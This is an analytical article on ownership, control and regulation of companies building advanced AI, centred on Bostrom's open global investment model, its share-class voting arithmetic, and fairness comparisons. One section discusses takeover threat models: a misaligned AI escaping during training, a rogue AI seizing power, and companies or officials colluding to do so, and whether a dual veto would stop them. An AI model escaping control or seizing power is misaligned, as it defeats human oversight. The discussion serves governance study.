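# Investor-owned, heavily regulated structures for developing advanced AI

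## Ownership, control and regulation: the choices behind any AI project

In an investor-owned, heavily regulated structure for developing advanced AI, private companies build the technology, people and institutions in many countries can buy the companies' shares, and a government supervises the work more closely than it would an ordinary firm's. The technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. The fullest statement of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The idea competes with proposals for a state project, a laboratory run jointly by several governments, and a treaty consortium whose members hold shares.

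Every AI project that may build AGI raises the questions of who should own the organisation, who should direct it and who should be able to stop it. People often call all three powers "control", which obscures how easily different parties can hold them.

### An invented company

Suppose that a company called Heron makes software that reads X-rays. Two founders together hold ten of its 100 shares, and a teachers' pension fund holds the other 90. Every share earns the same portion of any profit that Heron pays out, so the fund receives $900,000 of every $1 million distributed. But each of the founders' shares carries ten votes, while each of the fund's carries one. The founders therefore outvote the fund 100 to 90 and choose the directors, so the fund cannot remove the chief executive even though it owns 90% of the shares.

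Now suppose a health regulator in Heron's home country finds that the software misses tumours and forbids hospitals to use it. The regulator has no shares, no seat at Heron's meetings and no income from the company, but the ban would stand even if the founders and the fund cast all 190 votes against it. Under ordinary safety law, however, the regulator cannot order Heron to build a better product or choose who will work on it.

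### How a corporation divides power

The law treats a corporation as a kind of person that owns its own property, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. Its computers therefore belong to it, not to its shareholders. A share gives its holder rights against the company, usually to a vote and to part of the profit it pays out. The shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions, and the executives run everything else. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue them for breaching those duties.

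Those duties oblige directors to pursue profit less strictly than popular accounts suggest. As Bostrom points out, boards of ordinary American companies have considerable latitude in practice to weigh things other than immediate profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more. This is a for-profit company, such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. They may give up money for that purpose, but the legal form does not specify how much they should give up, and by itself it leaves the election of directors with the shareholders.

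Companies can also issue several classes of share, each with its own rights to profit and to votes, as Heron did. A golden share lets its holder veto or make specified decisions whatever the other shareholders want. Other classes carry no votes at all. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 34% of the company's non-voting stock and Google's parent Alphabet held 32%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). The two holdings were worth about $308 billion at the offer price.

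In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company's shares go on sale to anyone with a brokerage account. Before that, the company picks its investors and negotiates with each. Firms list mainly to reach more and cheaper capital, and to let early investors sell. Bostrom puts the cost of compliance at around $100 million a year for a company worth hundreds of billions, which hardly matters at that size. The other drawbacks are more serious. A listed company must disclose information useful to its competitors, its founders may lose control, and it has to explain itself to analysts every quarter. Bostrom gives the example of a chief executive who must tell Wall Street that the company gave up billions because it saw a 40% chance that its models were conscious. Hand-picked private investors might accept that, but public shareholders seem less likely to.

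### What a regulator can do that an owner cannot

Owners have authority only over their own company. If Heron's shareholders vote to withdraw a dangerous product, a competitor can sell the same thing the following week. Bostrom concedes that this happens in any version of his model with several rival AI companies. A regulator, by contrast, can bind every firm in its territory. It can also require a licence or a test before a product is sold, and punish firms that sell without it.

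Limited liability makes this power more important. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, even if the company causes damage far greater than its own value. An October 2026 opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that this privilege rests on an assumption that someone insures, regulates or compensates for the harm. Insurance and compensation funds pay after the event, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. That leaves licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to halt the work, all of which need a public body. The piece claims that the United States has none of these for the most advanced AI, and it dismisses the voluntary commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September. A reader can accept this reasoning and still think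 the catastrophe unlikely, because the argument depends on the harm being impossible to repay.

A government can control much of what a company does without owning shares in it. The United States typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin, Boeing or Northrop Grumman, but it is their main customer. It also decides who gets a security clearance and what the firms may share with foreigners, places its own inspectors in their plants, and can make them put its orders first under the Defense Production Act. Bostrom uses these firms to show how much control a government can have over privately owned companies, and he adds that investors in AI companies might reasonably fear the same tools.

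If the state nationalised Heron, it would collect the profit and appoint the directors while still writing the safety rules. It could then do things no ordinary regulator can, such as direct the research towards goals that earn no money. But no independent company would remain to refuse a bad order from the government. Bostrom values the division of powers between company and government for this reason. He describes it as a kind of "dual veto", in which a system goes ahead only if both the company and the host government (that of the country where the company is incorporated) allow it.

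There are stages between private ownership and full state ownership. In expropriation, a state takes owners' property, either openly or through taxes and rules that leave them little of its value. In soft nationalisation, the company remains privately owned but under extensive government control.

Two proposals from US Senator Bernie Sanders show the difference between owning AI companies and regulating them. In June 2026 he was proposing that the federal government take a 50% stake in AI companies. In a hostile op-ed, *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objected that a government with that stake would have reason to make sure the companies never failed. The objection is serious, since a regulator that profits from a product has a motive to approve it. By December Sanders was promoting a bill that relied on regulatory powers. According to TechRadar's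 *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison.

Others call for full nationalization or oppose any move toward it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes such calls as a reflexive response to every major technological revolution.

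### The rival models

The model for a **state project** is the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the US government built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, as MeriTalk reported. Bostrom also links the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote about it in 2024. The main motive was rivalry with China. Axios (2025) reported that both parties were eager to outcompete China and had little intention of regulating the industry. The commission also stressed public-private partnerships, so it was not necessarily proposing state ownership.

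The analogy with the Manhattan Project is awkward because Washington began that project, oversaw it and understood the science, whereas private companies began developing advanced AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this difference decisive. A state project would now have to buy the leading companies, seize them or outspend them. Public ownership also does not guarantee public oversight. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

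**A jointly run laboratory.** The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory that several governments fund and run together. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest version for AI, a laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing providers to block every outside training run above a set amount of computing power, and would lower that threshold as algorithms became more efficient. The laboratory's researchers would first try to match existing systems with designs they could prove safe, and would expand only if they succeeded. Members would share the benefits. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) makes a related proposal, for a global public agency that would be the main controller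 of AGI, and acknowledges that the obstacles are immense.

Bostrom doubts that such a laboratory could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or keep pace with companies. He also observes that founding it would not end competing projects. Hausenloy and colleagues answer the last point with a ban on outside development, which is the core of their plan. To protect secrets, they would let many countries join the ban but allow few people into the most sensitive research. They don't address whether governments would agree to any of this, and that is the proposal's weakest point, because without the ban the laboratory would be one more competitor.

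Intelsat was an intergovernmental consortium, created by treaty, that built and owned a global satellite network. Member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the network and used it. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for using this structure as a pattern in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), because they expect AGI to serve mainly commercial purposes and think a commercial precedent therefore fits better than a military or scientific one. Governments would be the voting owners, unlike in a company that anyone can buy into.

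**Regulated private companies.** Investors own the developers, boards direct them and governments keep the power to stop them. Bostrom's open global investment model is one version, which adds wide foreign shareholding and protection against seizure. He regards present arrangements as a rough approximation of it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would also keep many firms at work. Under its plan, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders while humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The plan depends much more on its restraints than on who holds the shares.

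The best argument against leaving AGI to regulated companies is that competing firms race each other and have little room to pause, while a single international project with a monopoly could slow down when its systems became dangerous. It might also protect those systems better from theft. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out these advantages and tentatively prefers an international project, but it also lists the monopoly's risks, which are abuse of concentrated power, slower innovation and worse decisions by a bureaucracy. It expresses little confidence in that preference and names well-regulated private development as the alternative that raises the most doubt. Much depends on whether reckless competition or an unchecked monopoly seems more dangerous.

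### Why the question is pressing

In mid-2025 Bostrom wrote that the leading private AI companies had found enough money without listing, though he expected the pool of investors to shrink as their needs reached hundreds of billions of dollars. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced the largest IPO on record. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the company and some existing holders sold $81.3 billion of shares and a private placement added $26 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including share options and similar claims. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts the company's spending commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion, more than eight times the total raised.

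OpenAI delayed its own listing and went back to private investors. It had raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it closed the first $11 billion of a new round at $1.25 trillion, having sought $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes these details to unnamed people and also reports that backers from the United Arab Emirates joined.

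The companies are choosing their owners now, while the law on who may stop them is unsettled. The Common Dreams piece called for Congress to act before the shares went on sale, arguing that huge spending commitments and quarterly guidance to shareholders would create a strong incentive against any pause. Bostrom counts wide shareholding as a protection, because influential people with money in a company will resist its confiscation. Both may be right about shareholders, who could also resist a safety rule that costs them money. When Anthropic listed, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) reported investor worries about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

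## Bostrom's open global investment model

Bostrom calls the open global investment (OGI) model "basically the status quo" and does not claim that much of it is new. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, remarked that "anything can be a model". Bostrom is not strongly committed to the idea. He worked it out so that people could compare it with better-known proposals. His model starts from the listed company, whereas most of those proposals start from an institution that nobody has built yet.

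Version 1.0 of the paper appeared on 10 July 2025 and already contained the whole design. By version 1.11, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 27 August, Bostrom had added an appendix comparing American property law with treaties, a footnote on golden shares, and a warning that by an "ideal type" he meant a pure pattern and not necessarily the best arrangement. LessWrong readers argued with him at length. Version 1.11 seems to be the latest. Longterm Wiki's copy of his home page still lists the paper as a working paper, below one he wrote in 2026.

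### The design and the reasons for it

The model has five elements:

- People, institutions and governments in many countries hold shares in the companies that develop AGI.
- Legal and other safeguards make it less likely that a state will expropriate those companies.
- The companies govern themselves more strictly than ordinary firms do.
- A government defines what counts as responsible development, and may become a partner in the company.
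- States add international agreements, to whatever extent these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom describes ownership and control in detail but says very little about regulation. He calls government rules the other half of the picture and leaves their details outside his paper. This makes the model very hard to refute. One reader proposed that governments forbid AI companies to make money from seriously harmful activities, and offer contracts and prizes for useful ones. Bostrom replied that both measures would be consistent with the model. The reader agreed that they fit the definition, but pointed out that Bostrom also recommends the model as cheap for governments and agreeable to the AI companies. A version that costs governments a great deal and angers the companies would lose those advantages.

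Bostrom answered that governments may buy shares but need not, and that the companies would mind state investment less than closure or nationalisation. His answer covers state investment but not strict rules, which the companies may well fight. The stricter the rules, the less anyone can count on the companies' consent as a reason to choose this model.

One of Bostrom's three motives for the design is to rely on property law, which courts, officials and investors have long used, instead of a scheme written specially for AGI. He expects any governance structure to come under great strain if AI progress becomes very fast, and he thinks familiar rules are more likely to hold.

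Bostrom also wants to spread ownership, particularly among powerful people, who would then have a reason to resist a seizure of the company. A foreign state with shares can gain from the company's success, which may make it slightly less inclined to race. He adds that the benefits would reach more people than if a few founders or a single state kept them. But a million small shareholders in poor countries would do little to prevent a seizure, so that protection depends mostly on rich and influential shareholders.

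Bostrom's remaining argument for the model is that it is feasible. The companies already exist, their owners and staff would probably prefer it to nationalisation, and it can start without a treaty. This argument is strong if AGI is only a few years away, but much weaker if AGI is several decades away, because there would then be time to negotiate something better.

Although Bostrom's example is American, he calls the model geographically neutral. A reader objected that it depends on reliable property rights and independent companies, and that China offers less of both. Bostrom replied that a Chinese company whose foreign investors lacked reasonable assurance about their rights would not count as an instance of the model, so the objection makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. That is a fair answer, but it means that a country adopting the model must convince foreign investors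 that their rights will be respected, as well as open its stock exchange to them.

### AGI Corp, from flotation to oversight

Bostrom illustrates a full version of the model with an imagined American company, AGI Corp. It could be an existing firm or a new one, and either an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. It sells shares on a stock exchange, in an offering designed to spread ownership widely from the start. Buyers include private individuals, foreign governments and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Even rival powers and their citizens can invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

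Ideally, charities and other independent organisations with a mission to benefit all of humanity also hold a significant portion. Some may have owned part of the company before it went public, and others can buy shares on the market. If AGI Corp were worth $1 trillion, a tenth of it would cost $100 billion, so a large charitable holding would most likely have to date from the company's early years.

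Bostrom suggests some alternatives for a company that does not want to list in New York. A separate listed fund or holding company could own a large part of the developer, which would itself stay private. The American securities regulator could waive some of its requirements. Or the company could list abroad, in London, Toronto, Singapore or Hong Kong, or in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda if it wanted as little regulation and disclosure as possible. Listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda would fit poorly with the closer supervision that forms the other half of the model. Outsiders learn a good deal about a company from what its stock exchange makes it publish, even though exchange rules are not safety rules.

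Once AGI Corp exists, friendly governments help it get ahead of its competitors. They can give it subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and hold its competitors back, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. With government support and weakened competitors, AGI Corp can probably raise money cheaply and use it to buy them. The US government can agree not to enforce antitrust law that would otherwise block these mergers.

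The company's charter provides for stronger internal governance than is usual in a large American corporation. For instance, the board might meet more often and have its own resources for checking on the managers. The US government keeps its ordinary power to make laws. It can forbid AGI Corp to release an unsafe product, halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards, and require technical staff to be vetted to guard against espionage. But it promises not to seize the company, and AGI Corp takes precautions in case the government breaks that promise, such as placing some of its data centres in other countries.

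The waivers fit oddly with the rest of this arrangement, and Bostrom doesn't say which rules a government might waive. A faster permit for a power line wouldn't weaken the model's safety provisions, but an exemption from testing would make them meaningless.

Bostrom calls the version with one favoured AGI company OGI-1 and the version with several companies OGI-N. OGI-N omits the special help for one company and the buying-up of its competitors. It can keep everything else in the example, including wide shareholding, stronger boards, safety law and the promises to investors. Bostrom notes that OGI-N is closer to the current situation.

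### What the votes are worth

AGI Corp may issue several classes of share. In Bostrom's example, every share earns a part of the profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000. He does not say how many shares of each class there would be, and the outcome depends heavily on that.

Suppose, then, that AGI Corp issues one billion shares in the quantities below, and that each share earns the same profit.

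| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of profits | Part of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 900 million | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 million | 10 | 900 million | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 billion | 1% | 84.7% |

If the company pays out $100 billion, class A receives $90 billion and class C $1 billion. Yet class C holders have more than five times as many votes as everyone else combined. They do not all need to agree, since a little over 5.9 million class C shares, or 0.59% of the company, carry a majority of all votes.

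A country whose government and citizens bought 200 million class A shares would reach 20% of the company and collect $20 billion of the payout. It would have 1.7% of the votes, the same as someone with 200,000 class C shares, or 0.02% of the company. A country limit on shares therefore does little to restrict foreign influence. A limit on votes would work quite differently, because a country could reach 20% of the votes with about 2.4 million class C shares.

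On these numbers, the public would share in AGI Corp's profits but have almost no control over the company. That is a problem for Bostrom, who presents voting rights as a peaceful and lawful way for people anywhere to take part in governing it. He says that the ratios are only illustrative and that ideally both profits and votes should be widely spread. Smaller ratios would help. If each class C share carried 100 votes instead of 1,000, class C would hold 36% of the votes, and it would lack a majority at any ratio up to 180 votes per share. A company could also keep the ratio and spread the class C shares among many holders.

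But Bostrom suggests other uses for these shares. Class C might go to "key parties" as founder shares, and classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. In a footnote, he adds that the United States could offer other countries the right to buy class C to persuade them to restrict their chip exports to its rivals. Shares can only work as a reward or an incentive if some people cannot have them. So the strongest votes would go to founders and to friends of the host government, unless the company's designers deliberately prevented it.

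Whoever holds class C would also have less reason than an ordinary owner to care about profit, because the class bears only 1% of any loss. A cautious founder could delay a dangerous product even if this cost other shareholders billions, and a founder who wanted power could spend other shareholders' money on gaining it. Separating votes from profits therefore weakens the profit motive and makes the company's decisions depend more on the character of a few people.

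A LessWrong commenter feared that the builders of a superintelligence would make it favour them over everybody else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that officials, heads of university departments and directors of charities also abuse their positions, and that the danger counts against his model only if it is worse in companies. The reply is reasonable, but it does not justify a class of share that would make the abuse easier, and the model does not need one. Another commenter thought the plan could work, but only if it heavily diluted or redistributed the existing owners' shares, so that a few early holders could not keep the votes. Bostrom relies on founders agreeing to his plan, and few would willingly agree to that condition.

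### One company or several

Bostrom takes no side between OGI-1 and OGI-N. He thinks the choice depends on what sort of technology AGI turns out to be.

If AGI is one more general-purpose technology, like electricity, the usual case for competition applies. Several companies will normally make faster progress than a monopolist and leave customers with more of the benefit, and nobody has to decide in advance which firm deserves to win. In Bostrom's view, wide shareholding works as well with many companies as with one. An investor worried that one company may end up with all the profits can buy shares in every plausible contender.

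Competition looks much worse if AGI carries a serious risk of a misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people and with goals that conflict with theirs, because a leader with rivals close behind has little room to pause. A monopoly can give the leader more time. For example, suppose the leader needs 12 months for safety work, its nearest American competitor is eight months behind, and its nearest foreign competitor is 14 months behind. In OGI-N, the American competitor passes the leader before the work is done. In OGI-1, the two have merged, so the leader finishes two months before the foreign competitor would catch up.

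If the foreign competitor is instead six months behind, the merger no longer helps enough, because half the safety work remains when the competitor catches up. Bostrom describes how American law could create a monopoly within the United States. Congress would make it illegal to run such a project without a licence, and officials would license only AGI Corp. For projects abroad he has weaker tools, namely diplomatic pressure on other countries to ban them and American influence over the supply of chips. He accepts that China might close its own projects more readily for a joint intergovernmental body than for an American company, but he thinks it very unlikely that the United States and China would both close theirs for anything.

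A single company can also act on its ethical concerns with less risk of losing sales to a competitor, which Bostrom treats as a reason to have one company or very few. But OGI-1 is also more dangerous if the company has bad intentions, because no competitor could offer the public an alternative or match its abilities. Bostrom says his model may discourage extreme concentrations of power, but this is less plausible for a company that has absorbed its competitors with government help than for five companies that watch each other.

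The case for one company is therefore strongest when the danger from a misaligned system is large and the leader is well ahead of both domestic and foreign developers. Without such a lead, OGI-1 creates the risks of monopoly but provides little extra time.

### Who can do what

An AGI company decides, within the law, which products to develop, who may buy them, at what price and for what uses. Bostrom assumes that it will mostly seek profit, but he expects its shareholders to care about more than their dividends because they will live in the world that its products change. Someone with $10,000 in AGI Corp would be foolish to accept even a small extra chance of dying for another $500 a year. This reasoning is sensible, but it helps only if the shareholders know about the danger and have enough votes to act on it, and most of them would not have enough votes on the numbers in the table.

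The host government can block a line of research or a product and demand protection against spies. It can also help the company by buying some of its stock, lowering its taxes or hindering its competitors. In the full version of the model, the government gives up certain powers. It could commit not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. It could still ban an unsafe system under these commitments.

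Other governments have weaker and more scattered powers. They can buy shares and vote them, regulate what AGI companies sell in their territory, and shut out a company that breaks their law. If the company is a public benefit corporation, Bostrom says, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting its public purpose. They can also put diplomatic and economic pressure on the US government, invoke any agreements it has signed and, as a last resort, seize data centres within their borders. Most of these powers affect the sale of a finished product or punish a breach of commitments, so a country that fears an accident during development in California can do little beyond using diplomacy and casting a minority of the votes.

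Citizens can vote, protest and lobby. They can refuse to buy from an AGI company or to work for one, and a skilled researcher's refusal may matter more than a customer's. If they have money, they can also buy shares. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, although he calculates that ownership would still be less unequal worldwide than under an American state project. Their governments, pension funds, churches or charities could hold shares for them and decide democratically how to vote.

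### Officials inside the company

Officials can take months or years to draft a regulation, consult on it, revise it and bring it into force. If AI systems improve greatly in that time, the rule may cover a system that nobody uses any more. Bostrom thinks faster drafting would not be enough, because many of the decisions will be unique and highly technical, and no general rule can settle them in advance. He compares the situation to a military campaign, which depends on commanders in the field judging circumstances that nobody foresaw.

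Suppose AGI Corp finds that its newest model can do most of the work of improving itself, and must decide that week whether to let it continue. A law passed two years earlier may require a safety test, but the people who wrote the test had never seen such a model, so someone has to judge whether a pass is still meaningful. If only the company's staff know enough to judge, the government has the legal power to refuse but can't use it effectively.

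Bostrom thinks that effective oversight may need an unusually close connection between government and company. In the mildest form, the company agrees to meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, perhaps joined at critical moments by congressional leaders or the president. In a stronger form, government representatives work inside the company, or a board monitors it continuously. In the strongest form, the company and the state become partners. If the government held a golden share, Bostrom would call the arrangement a form of soft nationalisation and a weaker instance of his model.

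Bostrom acknowledges that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions. This weakens his case for the company, which he prefers partly because its legal framework is old and well tested. In a very fast transition, much would depend on the judgment of a few executives and officials. A state project or an international laboratory would depend on a few people in the same way.

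### A rogue AI, or a company that seizes power

One LessWrong reader suspected that the model amounted to letting companies do as they liked. He found nothing in it about an AI that tries to take over the world on its own, or about a company that uses its AI to do so. Bostrom rejected the suspicion, saying that governments in his model would regulate companies or form partnerships with them. He largely agreed about the rogue AI, saying that the model does not particularly address it and that all the governance models share the concern.

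He then said that the company and the host government would each have a veto, while a state project would have only one. The government can closely monitor AGI companies to guard against one trying to seize power, but a state laboratory or another part of a government might try to seize power too. He thought that having two vetoes might be some advantage, but called the issue complicated.

The benefit of the government's extra veto depends entirely on how often officials see a danger that AGI Corp has overlooked or ignored. Suppose that the company and the government would each wrongly approve one dangerous system in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only 4% of dangerous systems. But if the officials have no test results except the company's own, whatever misled the company misleads them too, and 20% get through, the same share as without the veto. If the officials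 catch half of what the company missed, 10% get through.

Unfortunately, several features of the model would make the two judgments converge. Officials who work inside the company would get their information from its staff. A government that has subsidised AGI Corp, bought its stock and suppressed its competitors would have a strong interest in its success. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a short summary of the model, describes a government framework that supports the companies' efforts to create AGI while enforcing safety rules on them. The same officials may find it hard to do both.

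The design also creates a conflict of interest. Bostrom wants political elites to own shares so that they will resist confiscation. Some of them will make or influence decisions about whether AGI Corp may release its next system, and a refusal would cost them money. The model would let a government bar the responsible officials from owning shares and fund its own tests and experts. But the extra safeguards Bostrom asks for when he discusses deep government involvement are meant to reassure shareholders.

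Competition weakens the company's veto further. Suppose five companies would each independently refuse to build a certain dangerous system 80% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the government wrongly permits such systems 20% of the time, one would be built in about 13% of cases, compared with 4% for a single company, so most of the safety in OGI-N has to come from the government.

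A veto also works only on decisions that somebody submits for approval. It would not stop a company that secretly trains a system in order to seize power, or a misaligned AI that escapes during training. Inspections, secure computers and tests during development might catch such things, but Bostrom leaves these regulatory details to others. The dual veto fails if the company's leaders and the government's leaders plan a seizure of power together, because both will consent.

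His comparison with a state project also needs some qualification. A government that owned an AGI laboratory could put an independent safety agency in charge of licensing it, and courts and legislators could have a say, so there would also be at least two points at which someone could refuse. Bostrom is right that a project run in secret by the security services would probably lack them. A company's advantage is that it starts out with its own owners, directors and lawyers, whom the government would have to overcome, whereas a state project would have only the checks that the government chose to create.

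Governance proposals differ in how much they share the problem of a rogue AI. An enforced ban on building superintelligence addresses it directly by preventing anyone from building a system that could take over. It is uncertain whether states would agree to such a ban and manage to enforce it.

### Stopping instead

Some of Bostrom's readers want such a ban. The most forceful of them wrote that the only safe AGI is no AGI. He would refuse to gamble even at odds of 99 to one in favour of humanity flourishing, because losing would be permanent and most of the people at risk have never agreed to the bet. He argued that nobody has shown AI alignment to be possible even in principle, whereas people do know how to halt development. He cited growing support among British and American politicians as a sign that campaigning works.

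Bostrom replied that his paper does not discuss whether anyone should develop AGI. It compares ways to govern the development, and someone who wants to stop it completely should presumably choose something else. He added that he thinks people are more likely to align AI than to shut it down. Much of the disagreement is about which of these is more likely.

They also disagree about values. Bostrom argued that, from what he called a mundane perspective, people alive today can expect to live longer if AGI arrives, even if the chance of aligning it is quite small. Suppose a woman has 40 years left without AGI. With it, she lives five more years until it arrives, and then either dies at once or, if the system is aligned, gains another 1,000 years. Her expected remaining lifespan with AGI is five years plus 1,000 years times the chance of alignment, which exceeds 40 years if that chance is above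 3.5%.

The calculation compares AGI soon with no AGI ever, so it does not settle whether to wait. If the chance of alignment were 50% now and 60% after ten more years of research, the woman could expect 505 years without a pause and 615 with one. A man with only ten years left would die during the pause, before he could benefit. So even by this measure, a pause that makes AI safer favours the young over the old. The calculation also leaves out future generations and the question of who may take such a risk on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom himself said that the mundane perspective omits much that is relevant.

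He later returned to the question of timing in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes it as a mathematical case for cautious acceleration and contrasts it with the warnings in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His ownership model does not depend on cautious acceleration. Someone who favours a long pause could still want widely held companies to resume the work afterwards, and OGI-1 would make a pause easier for the leading developer than open competition does.

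The model might nevertheless make a permanent halt harder to achieve. The host government would keep its legal power to stop development, but many more wealthy and influential people would stand to lose money if it did. A permanent ban would cost shareholders about as much as a seizure without compensation, so those who bought shares partly to protect against seizure would be unlikely to welcome a ban.

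Bostrom intends the model for an intermediate stage between the present and full superintelligence. He finds it very difficult to imagine good government for a world that people share with digital minds of many kinds. He hopes that by then decision-makers will see more clearly what they need, and they may have superintelligent advisers to help with reforms. In the meantime, the model might reduce conflict and give whatever comes next a better start.

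The arrangement may be difficult to end. AGI Corp's assets would lie in several countries, its owners would include some of the most powerful people in the world, and governments would have repeatedly promised to leave it alone. Bostrom proposes these protections to guard the company against a greedy or frightened state, but they would also hinder a later government, or group of governments, that wanted to replace the company with something fairer. He sets no date or level of capability at which the arrangement should end, and he gives nobody the authority to end it.

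## Who would gain: the fairness argument and its arithmetic

Because the arrangement could be so hard to end, it matters who owns the companies at the start. Bostrom concludes that worldwide shareholding is arguably fairer than any project that one country owns and controls, though many people assume that a government project would share the gains more fairly than a company would. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its economic output, so an American state project would leave out the other 95.8% of humanity. Anyone with savings and a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company, and many others would own a little through a pension fund, index fund or state investment fund.

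### How the Gini coefficient favours shareholding

Bostrom supports this conclusion with the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally people share something. It is 0 if everybody has the same amount and very nearly 1 if one person has everything. The calculation uses a curve that shows what share of the total holdings belongs to each share of the population, counting up from the person with the least. The share of people runs along the bottom and the share of holdings up the side. If everyone is equal, the curve is a straight diagonal, and the more unequal the holdings, the further it sags below that line. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under the curve.

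For the national project, Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. The curve is flat for the first 95.8% of humanity and rises in a straight line over the last 4.2%. The area under it, B, is a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B = 0.958, or about 0.96.

His figure for world share ownership, 0.90 to 0.92, is an estimate, and he acknowledges that standard databases do not measure it precisely. He starts from the figure of 0.889 for all wealth in Credit Suisse's 2022 databook and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth.

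A modest error in the estimate could erase the difference. Suppose one person in five owns shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is 0.6. The worldwide coefficient is then 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.92. But if the coefficient among owners is 0.8, the worldwide coefficient is 0.96, the same as for the national project.

### The richest 1%

Another common measure of inequality, the share held by the top 1%, reverses the ranking. Bostrom does not make this comparison. Americans are 4.2% of humanity and all have the same stake in the national project, so the top 1% of humanity holds 1 ÷ 4.2 of it, or about 24%.

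Under share ownership, the richest 1% would hold considerably more. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* covers 56 markets with over 92% of the world's wealth. At the end of 2025, 58 million people with at least $1 million each held 48.4% of the personal wealth in those markets. They make up about 1% of the world's 5.6 billion adults, a total from WID.world's *Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. WID.world estimates a lower share of world wealth for the richest 1%, at 37%.

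The table assumes that people would buy AGI shares in proportion to their wealth.

| Measure | US national project with equal stakes | Shares in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.96 | about 0.89 |
| Held by the best-off 1% | 24% | 37% to 48% |
| Held by the best-off 10% | 100% | about 75% |
| Held by the worst-off half | 0% | 2% |
| Held by Americans | 100% | about 36% |

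Since shares are more concentrated than wealth, the right-hand column probably understates how much the richest would own. If the American ratio of 54 to 35 held worldwide, WID.world's 37% would become 57%. The left-hand column also generously assumes that Americans would really control the project equally. Bostrom considers that optimistic, especially for a secret project.

The two measures give conflicting results because the Gini coefficient responds strongly to the billions of people whom a national project would leave with nothing, while the top 1% figure does not reflect them. Someone who worries mainly about excluding most countries therefore has reason to prefer worldwide shareholding, but someone who worries mainly about a very rich elite does not.

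Suppose that AGI Corp pays out $1 trillion a year. In the national project, each of about 344 million Americans would receive $2,900. If the money were instead divided in proportion to wealth, as measured by WID.world, adults would receive an average of $6,600 each in the richest 1% and $7 each in the poorest half. Shareholding would give the poorest half of humanity almost nothing. The main beneficiaries outside America would be people who already have savings, such as a German engineer or a Japanese pensioner.

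### Taxes, charities and cheaper products

Bostrom argues that his model looks substantially fairer once governments tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens, which both the company's home country and its shareholders' countries could do. But he notes elsewhere that the revenue would go mainly to the country of incorporation, so a large part of it would reach the same 4.2% of people who would own the national project. To cut the richest 1%'s share of the profits to 24%, governments would have to take about 36% of the profits, by WID.world's figure, or 51%, by UBS's, and spend all of it on the other 99%.

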